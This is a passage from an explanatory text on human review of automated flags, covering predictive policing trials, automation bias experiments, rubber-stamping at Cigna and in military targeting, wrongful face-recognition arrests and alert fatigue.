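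Neither telling officers about the flags nor using unmarked cars had a measurable benefit. Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the squares than the control districts, but the result was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. The areas were so small that the five control districts together recorded only 68 property crimes in them in three months. In a separate three-month test on violent crime, no group showed a clear reduction.

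Researchers also rode along on 101 shifts and found that even the dedicated cars spent much of their time elsewhere. HunchLab's developers had heard from another city that officers got bored of returning to the same place, so they added a little randomness to the choice of squares.

### A list of people

In 2013 the Chicago police tried flagging people instead of places. Their Strategic Subject List named the 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of gun violence, and the department referred them to local commanders for preventive help. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND. It compared the people on the list with a similar group, because people had not been put on the list at random.

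People on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting, but police were more likely to arrest them for one. *Predictions Put Into Practice* suggests that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in open cases. If so, a flag meant to prevent violence made arrests more likely, and training a model on those arrests would treat them as evidence that its predictions were correct.

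### What runs now

None of the products in these trials survives in its original form. Geolitica announced no successor when it prepared to close at the end of 2023, and its customers moved to ResourceRouter, a patrol system from SoundThinking, which had bought HunchLab in 2018. SoundThinking told The Markup that it was taking over some of Geolitica's algorithms but none of its crime prediction code, so the old results are weak evidence of how well SoundThinking's current system works.

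Dubai's police use AI maps to track emergencies and guide patrols (Ali, 2026, *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*). In the United States, the rules have not kept up with police use of AI, according to Watford (2026, *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*). Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It allows tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban concerns predictions about people, so ordinary maps of risky places generally fall outside it.

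US agencies still flag people. A September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, described on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Officers find out what is in a car only if they stop it, so counting successful searches could not show whether the flags work better than stopping cars at random. To find out, the police would also need to stop some unflagged drivers at random, which would mean stopping more people who are under no suspicion.

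## Automation bias

At the invented welfare agency, Ben confirmed 60% of the false flags because he and the model relied on the same features. Reviewers can also repeat a model's errors just because they know its output. Automation bias means following a system's cue, or the lack of one, instead of checking available evidence that contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s in research on pilots.

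The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong cue. Suppose the market trader's file contains invoices that explain her irregular deposits. A reviewer who confirms the flag without opening them makes this error. An error of omission is failing to act because no cue came. A pilot makes this error by letting the plane drift off its altitude because no alarm sounds, although the altimeter shows the drift.

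Reviewers who open only flagged claims cannot make errors of omission about unflagged ones, because they have no evidence on those claims. They can still make such an error within a flagged claim, for example if the software highlights two suspicious documents and the reviewer skips a third.

Confirming a mistaken flag is automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise the contradiction by thinking it through. If the trader's invoices were in another agency's archive, confirming the flag would be a mistake but not automation bias.

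### Experiments in the cockpit

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had pilots handle a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots who used it did so, as Jovchevski and colleagues recount. Among pilots with a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Some pilots would therefore have chosen the wrong engine anyway, and the automated checklist explains about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

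Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a later simulation in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that a message on that display alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

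People's accounts of what they checked can also be wrong. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that were not there. A reviewer who says she checked the evidence before confirming a flag may likewise be mistaken, even if she is sincere.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both kinds of error with 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. The students had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

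The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on the experiment, adds that 23% of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions and only one followed none.

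### Saved effort or too much trust

One explanation for automation bias is that people accept the system's output to save the time and attention that checking takes, since the system is usually right. The other is that they trust the system more than its performance warrants. If people are saving effort, they should mostly fail to look at the contrary evidence, whereas if they trust the system too much, they may look at it and follow the system anyway.

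On average, the students in Skitka's study estimated that their automated aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, which is more consistent with saving effort than with trusting the aid too much.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted it, depending on the experiment. Most of them had not looked at every reading needed to verify the diagnosis. Few of the people who had looked at every necessary reading made the error.

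In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments published since 2015 and concluded that trust and task difficulty were the main causes of automation bias. In one of the experiments, on skin lesions, trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much dermatologists relied on the AI.

The two explanations may apply in different conditions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's team found that believing computers to be superior strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice when all the evidence was clearly visible. When people had to work to find the evidence, their attention mattered much more than their beliefs.

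Manzey and colleagues also suggest that some participants who opened the display that contradicted the aid did not take in what it showed. They call this "looking-but-not-seeing". So if a welfare agency's log shows that a reviewer opened the trader's invoices, that doesn't prove she considered them.

### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the system's cue without consulting the contrary evidence, as when she confirms the flag on the market trader without opening the invoices. In strong automation bias, she sees the evidence and defers to the system anyway. She reads the invoices, finds that they explain the deposits, and still confirms the flag because she assumes the model is more likely to be right. Putting the invoices at the top of the file could prevent the first mistake but not the second.

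The weak form of automation bias has been described as negligence, and the strong form as handing over a judgement that the reviewer has a duty to make. One cited example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

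Those numbers are weak evidence of excess trust. Chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29 even if switching did no harm on average. The experts also could not know in advance which switches would turn out badly, so counting only the 38 as biased relies on hindsight.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on how reliable the system is, not on how confident the person feels. Being unsure of oneself is therefore not enough to make it reasonable to defer after seeing contrary evidence. They imagine a loan officer who thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident. An AI rates her as high-risk. He knows that the AI learned from data with too few gig workers, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. This example suggests that it is better to judge deference by whether the person had a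 reason at the time to expect the system to be wrong about the case than by the outcome.

Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found their clearest evidence for the strong form of automation bias in a game where players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

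### Similar behaviour with other causes

It is often sensible to follow a system. A reviewer who can't verify an output has good reason to accept it if she knows the system is more accurate than she is on such cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their first judgement. Counting changed ratings would not separate the first group, who had used the AI to find evidence, from the second, who may have used it in place of evidence.

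Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated process, such as when a pilot stops watching the gauges because the autopilot has worked well so far. It overlaps with weak automation bias, and Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. The main difference is that complacency concerns watching a process over time, while automation bias concerns a decision on a particular case.

A reviewer with too little time may also confirm wrong flags, but Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias if the workload made checking unreasonable. The fault then lies with whoever set the workload, and training the reviewer to be less trusting would not help. Approvals that take seconds may result from such a workload rather than from automation bias.

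Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and disregarding it when it does not. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to decide on teachers' employment with the help of a score. According to Romeo and Conti, participants were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a Dutch teacher with a similar score. Automation bias would make people follow the score whatever the teacher's name. An agency can distinguish selective adherence from automation bias by comparing how often its reviewers confirm similar flags for different groups.

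Romeo and Conti found two experiments, one with police officers and one on mental health diagnoses, in which people mainly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought. The most common measure in their review is how often people agree with incorrect recommendations. That measure alone cannot separate automation bias from other causes, such as prior beliefs, or from mistakes people would have made without advice.

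### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide on the next step. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

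| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

These differences are very large, but part of each could come from right suggestions raising accuracy rather than wrong ones lowering it. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but compared neither with unaided reading.

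*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers read scans with and without AI. On scans containing cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses are errors of omission. The readers had the whole image in front of them, but the lack of a mark on the cancer seems to have made them less likely to see it.

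*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim et al., 2025) tested errors of commission on brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 with or without the AI. The experiment had only nine readers, so it's hard to know whether other very experienced readers would be equally unaffected.

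### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

People might follow wrong advice from anybody, so researchers can test whether the source matters by showing everyone the same error and changing only the label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either "a colleague" or "an AI". A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The fair grade was 8 for half of the teachers, so the 5 was too harsh, and 2 for the other half, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

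When the grade was too harsh, teachers who saw it labeled as an AI's ended up an average of 1.59 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.39 points for those who saw it labeled as a colleague's. After adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subjects and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimated the AI label's effect at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, they found no significant difference between the labels. The estimate for lenient grades is imprecise enough to be compatible with a similar effect, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

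Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still strayed from the fair grade by almost half of the three-point gap, on average, so most of the error was not due to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. The AI label seems to increase the influence of advice in some settings, as in Klingbeil's game, but a human colleague's flag would also sway a reviewer.

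It is less clear why teachers let harsh grades stand more often when they came from the AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient version, and they gave these ratings only after grading. If harshness itself makes an AI more convincing, that would matter for fraud flags, because a fraud flag is an accusation, but one grading exercise is not enough evidence to assume that it does.

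### What experience and training change

Professional experience helps mainly against false flags. Romeo and Conti call experience the most important protection in the studies they reviewed. In one of those studies, wrong automated readings of heart traces cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from 85% to 42% and that of other physicians from 86% to 27%. But in the mammography experiment, experience reduced errors of commission while errors of omission stayed about the same. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in a 1998 study made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

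Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither, so adding a second reviewer who sees the same flag may not help much.

Seeing the system fail seems to reduce automation bias more than hearing that it can. In the life-support experiments, people whose aid had failed during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. A general course on AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course helped.

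More knowledge of AI doesn't always mean less bias. In a multi-country survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), 9,000 people classified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. According to Romeo and Conti, people who knew the least about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to appropriate reliance. One explanation is that people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The researchers couldn't assign AI knowledge at random, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

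Accountability is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies, lists it among the measures that reduce the bias, and Dratsch also recommends it. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more conscientious. In a hiring experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

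In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) also found that people in a medical setting adopted an AI's biases less when they were warned. Another option is to have reviewers form a view before they see the system's. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

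### New errors and better results

Many experiments contain far more system errors than people would meet in practice. Sánchez makes this criticism of the mammography experiment, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. A high error rate inflates the number of bad decisions, so an experiment can exaggerate how often automation bias does harm. Participants who keep seeing the system fail may also be more careful than they would be at work, and the experiment could then understate how likely a person is to follow any particular error.

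Whether a system helps overall depends on its error rate. Let e be the share of cases it gets wrong, G the gain in people's accuracy when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × G − e × L

The gains and losses cancel when e = G / (G + L). The table applies this formula to Skitka's flight experiment and to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), in which people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback.

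| Participants | Gain when the system is right | Loss when it is wrong | Error rate at which they cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight simulator | 13 points | 52 points | 20% |
| Everyone who interpreted the X-rays | 13 points | 5 points | 74% |
| Students who interpreted the X-rays | 13 points | 10 points | 58% |

The loss was much smaller with the X-rays, possibly because people had settled on their own answer before seeing the AI's. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way at other error rates, which is doubtful because they would trust a worse system less.

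The flight aid failed on 12% of events, so it should have helped overall, and it did. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed. The abstract of the published article leaves out this limit when it says that they did better.

Trials in real clinics can also show a net gain. A Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI support. Women in the AI group were no more likely to develop a cancer that surfaced between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The additional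 cancers that the AI helped radiologists find made up for any they missed because the AI didn't flag them.

Some experts rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, which meant counting the same evidence twice when both reflected it.

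In fraud queues, unlike in medical screening, most flags are wrong. At the invented agency, 86% of flags are false, which is above every break-even rate in the table. If its reviewers reacted to flags the way people in these experiments reacted to advice, they would judge claims more accurately without knowing which ones the model had flagged. That supports DWP's practice of hiding the model's involvement from its employees.

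## Rubber-stamping

An agency's records may show that a reviewer confirmed the flag on the market trader without opening the trader's invoices, but they rarely show why. The reviewer may have assumed that the model was right, which would be automation bias. Or she may have had 200 files to close that day, a bonus that depended on closing them, or a manager who had told her to confirm whatever the model flagged.

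Rubber-stamping means confirming flags without weighing the evidence in the case, whatever the cause. By this definition, all of these reviewers did it, and an auditor can look for it without knowing their motives. To stop it, however, the agency has to find the cause. A warning about AI errors may help a reviewer who trusts the model too much, but it won't help one who has 200 files to review.

Some reviewers who uphold many wrong flags are not rubber-stamping. At the invented agency, Ben confirms 60% of the wrong flags, but he may read every file closely and be suspicious of the same features that led the model to flag it. A reviewer who confirms every flag without reading the file, meanwhile, will usually be right if the flags are usually right.

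### Signs in the records

Time per case is easy to record, but it can be misleading. Nobody can read a 12-page file in four seconds, but some cases need only a glance, such as a face alert in which the passer-by is clearly decades older than the wanted man. A file that stayed open for half an hour may have been left open while the reviewer did something else. A low average can also hide careful work on a few hard cases, but it limits how many there can be. If reviews average ten seconds, at most one in six can have lasted a minute, because those reviews alone would account for all the time spent.

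Software can also log which documents a reviewer opens. If a reviewer never opened the invoices, they cannot have considered them. But a reviewer may open a document without taking it in, as some participants in the life-support experiments seem to have done. Reviewers who know about the log can also click through every document. Sometimes the file contains nothing that could contradict the flag, and the reviewer would have to phone the claimant to learn more.

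Another sign of rubber-stamping is that rejecting a flag takes more effort than confirming it. For example, reviewers may be able to confirm a flag with one button but have to fill in a long form to reject it. This pressures them to confirm flags, but some may resist, so the design alone does not show whether they rubber-stamped.

The override rate, here the share of flags that reviewers reject, can prove a lot when combined with the precision of the flags, but means little without it.

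### What an override rate can prove

Let u be the share of flags that reviewers uphold and p the precision. True flags make up only p of the queue, so reviewers who uphold more than that must be upholding some false ones:

share of flags wrongly upheld ≥ u − p

The two sides are equal if the reviewers uphold every true flag. At the invented agency, p is 14%. If its reviewers upheld 95% of flags, an auditor could work out without opening any files that they wrongly upheld at least 81% of all flags, and so penalised more than 4,600 honest people.

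At a precision of 99%, the same 95% uphold rate may be sound. The formula gives a negative number, so the reviewers need not have upheld any false flags, and any they did uphold make up at most 1% of the queue. But they must have cleared true flags amounting to at least 4% of the queue, so they would have made fewer errors by confirming every flag unread.

The table applies the formula to the 5,750 flags in the invented queue.

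| Reviewer | Flags upheld | Least share wrongly upheld | Actual share wrongly upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 21% | 7% | 9% |
| Ben | 64% | 50% | 52% |
| Someone who upholds every flag | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Someone who upholds 800 flags at random | 14% | 0% | 12% |

A high override rate therefore does not prove that a reviewer was careful. The person who upholds 800 flags at random rejects 86% of all flags, more than Anna does, but penalises 689 honest people and catches only 111 of the 800 frauds. The formula shows Ben's wrongful penalties, but not whether he read the files.

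Precision must be measured independently of the reviewers' decisions. If an agency counts a flag as true whenever a reviewer upholds it, as banks often do with their alerts, u and p are the same number and the formula always gives zero. A separate team could instead investigate a random sample of flags without seeing what the first reviewer decided. A sample of 200 flags would be enough to estimate the agency's precision at 14%, give or take about 5 percentage points. Sampling error of that size could not explain the gap between 14% and the 95% of flags that reviewers upheld.

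An agency can also plant files with known wrong flags in the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. That measures their accuracy directly, although a reviewer like Ben would do badly on it too.

### Claims refused in batches

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a system called PXDX to check whether the diagnosis on a claim justifies the procedure. If the diagnosis and procedure codes match, the system approves the claim automatically. If they do not, one of Cigna's doctors can refuse it. The DWP's advances model also automates approvals and leaves refusals to a person.

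In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were refusing claims without reading them. According to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

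Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, or 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. They could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of these claims, even if they spent no time on the rest. This average is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, as is the doctors' ability to refuse claims without opening the patient's file. The rate at which they overrode the flags would add little evidence without data on how often a mismatch between the codes means that Cigna does not owe the money.

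Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. Faster payment benefits people whose codes match, but it doesn't show what the doctors did with the other claims.

If the reported figures are right, the doctors' psychology is probably not the main cause. A former official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that its creators thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's legal department approved it. Cigna could also save millions of dollars a year when patients did not appeal, according to Becker's. Training the doctors to be more sceptical of PXDX would change little if the company wanted them to refuse claims in batches.

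Patients suing Cigna accuse it in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) of using PXDX to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". A federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead in March 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, because they had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. Even if no doctor read a patient's claim, the patient may still have to show that the insurer owed the money.

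The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the parties had agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both this case and a second class action over PXDX.

### Reasons required only for disagreement

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do in individual cases. In 2024 The Guardian reported, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but did not have to give a reason for accepting one.

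The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, and that a human remains responsible for each decision. Neither point answers the criticism, because officials can rubber-stamp a simple rule's output as easily as a neural network's, and they can be responsible for decisions they barely looked at.

A better defence of the design is that written reasons for rejections help the people who maintain a tool find its mistakes, whereas reasons for acceptances would mostly repeat the tool's output. The time reviewers spend explaining rejections depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the invented welfare agency adopted the same form and each explanation took five minutes, a reviewer with 100 flags would need to reject about 86 of them and spend more than seven hours writing explanations. If 99% of the flags were correct, it would take five minutes.

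The form is evidence that officials had a reason to agree with the tool, but it doesn't show whether they agreed for that reason. To find out, one would need to know how often they accepted recommendations and, from an independent check, how often the recommendations were right. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest making agreement take more effort, with tools that make users reflect before they accept an output. That would slow reviewers down, so it could only work where they have the time.

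### Lavender and the lack of time to check

During the war in Gaza, the Israeli army used software called Lavender, which processed large amounts of data to list potential human targets. In interviews for +972 Magazine in 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that analysts often approved these targets with minimal scrutiny. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

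The army disputed the officers' account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful. The army's rules may well require this, but the officers were describing what happened in practice. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what material they opened would help settle the disagreement.

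According to Abraham's sources, the army had checked a sample of Lavender's output and found it right about 90% of the time. If that figure was correct and analysts approved every target, about one in ten was a mistake. A fraud office might accept that error rate, since an honest claimant can appeal and get her money back, but a mistake by Lavender could kill the person and anyone nearby. Checking that the target was a man would catch the error if Lavender had picked a woman, but not if it had picked the wrong man.

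Some writers have called these approvals automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, because they don't count errors that people had no reasonable chance to catch. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends on why the reviews were short. An analyst who had to decide in 20 seconds was in a different position from one who could have taken an hour but thought 20 seconds was enough. Both would be rubber-stamping, and the second could show automation bias despite having more time.

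Time pressure also makes it hard to distinguish rubber-stamping from real review. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the American Patriot missile system as an example of automation bias. In 2003 it shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Unlike an analyst who never opens the file, they had contrary evidence, but air defence operators have little time to consider such evidence.

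### When a lead becomes an arrest

Detectives can use face recognition to search a photo database for people who resemble an unknown suspect. Police policies often treat a match only as a lead. Under a policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities, for instance, a match alone does not establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires the investigator to establish through other evidence that the matched person is the perpetrator.

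A hypothetical search shows why such rules are needed. Suppose a database contains a million people, and the software gives a very high score to one in every 100,000 people who are not the suspect. About ten innocent people will then score that high. Even if the suspect is in the database and also scores that high, a person with such a score has only about a one in eleven chance of being him.

Comparing the photographs by eye adds less evidence than it seems to, because the software flagged these people for their resemblance to the suspect. A witness who picks one of them out of a photo line-up may be responding to the same resemblance. Receipts, phone records and work schedules are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's appearance.

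Robert Dillon's lawsuit accuses the police of ignoring evidence of this kind. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. Face recognition software flagged Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same man. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that Dillon told the police he had been more than 300 miles away. They arrested him, and the authorities later cleared him.

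The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing the city and others on Dillon's behalf. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that police let an AI system "stand in for an investigation". According to News From The States, the suit alleges that the investigating officer treated the match as near-certain and left evidence of Dillon's innocence out of the warrant application. Police also allegedly did not check the restaurant's ordering records or any phone records.

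Dillon is one of 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in this way in the United States, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. The list goes back to at least January 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him overnight (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*). Police also arrested Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, on a warrant from Maryland, where she had never been. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) reports that she later learned the Maryland police had relied on a false match. The count of 15 includes only cases that became public, and calculating how often such arrests are wrongful would also require the total number of arrests that began with a match.

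In Reno, Nevada, an arresting officer later agreed that the arrest was wrong. He testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on face recognition needed corroboration and that he had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A rule that a match is only a lead offers little protection if nobody checks for other evidence before the arrest. A judge can make that check when police apply for a warrant, but only if they disclose in the application that the suspect's name came from a face match.

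### Osorio v. Kilmer

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and left when the teller refused. Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. At most one could have been the man at the bank, so the result itself gave Kilmer a reason to investigate further.

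Kilmer concluded that the suspect was Osorio. The lawsuit alleges that Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match. His department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. When he applied for an arrest warrant, he wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and did not mention the software. The court therefore could not have known that the identification needed corroboration.

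Police arrested Osorio in Florida and took him to Kentucky, where he faced felony forgery charges. Accounts differ on the arrest date. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters, puts the arrest in 2024, the year of the incident at the bank. Uniting Now, which gives a more detailed chronology, reports that police arrested him on 9 January 2025 and that he left jail on bond on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man went to the bank.

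Osorio sued Kilmer in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky to dismiss the case. He claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued for damages unless they violated clearly established law.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused in November 2026. According to ID Tech, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Uniting Now reports that the judge compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy.

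The ruling is a refusal to dismiss the case, not a final judgment. At this stage, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer can still dispute them, including the allegation that he did nothing to check the match. The denial of immunity also applies only to this stage.

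## Caseload, ignored alerts and content moderation

Osorio's complaint is that a detective trusted a flag too much. Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Some stop paying attention because most alerts are unimportant, some see a true case so rarely that they stop expecting one, and some lose confidence in the software after seeing it make a mistake.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts after many of them have proved false or unimportant. Hospitals are a good place to look for it because their prescribing software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact, and records whether they change the prescription or override the warning.

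Doctors often override drug interaction warnings. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings, or 92%, in 2020.

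These rates exaggerate how often doctors ignore a warning's advice. The reasons the Saudi doctors gave most often for an override were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. In both cases the doctor kept the prescription but took the advice. If those answers were honest, doctors disregarded at most 37% of the warnings, but a doctor in a hurry can choose any reason that closes the window.

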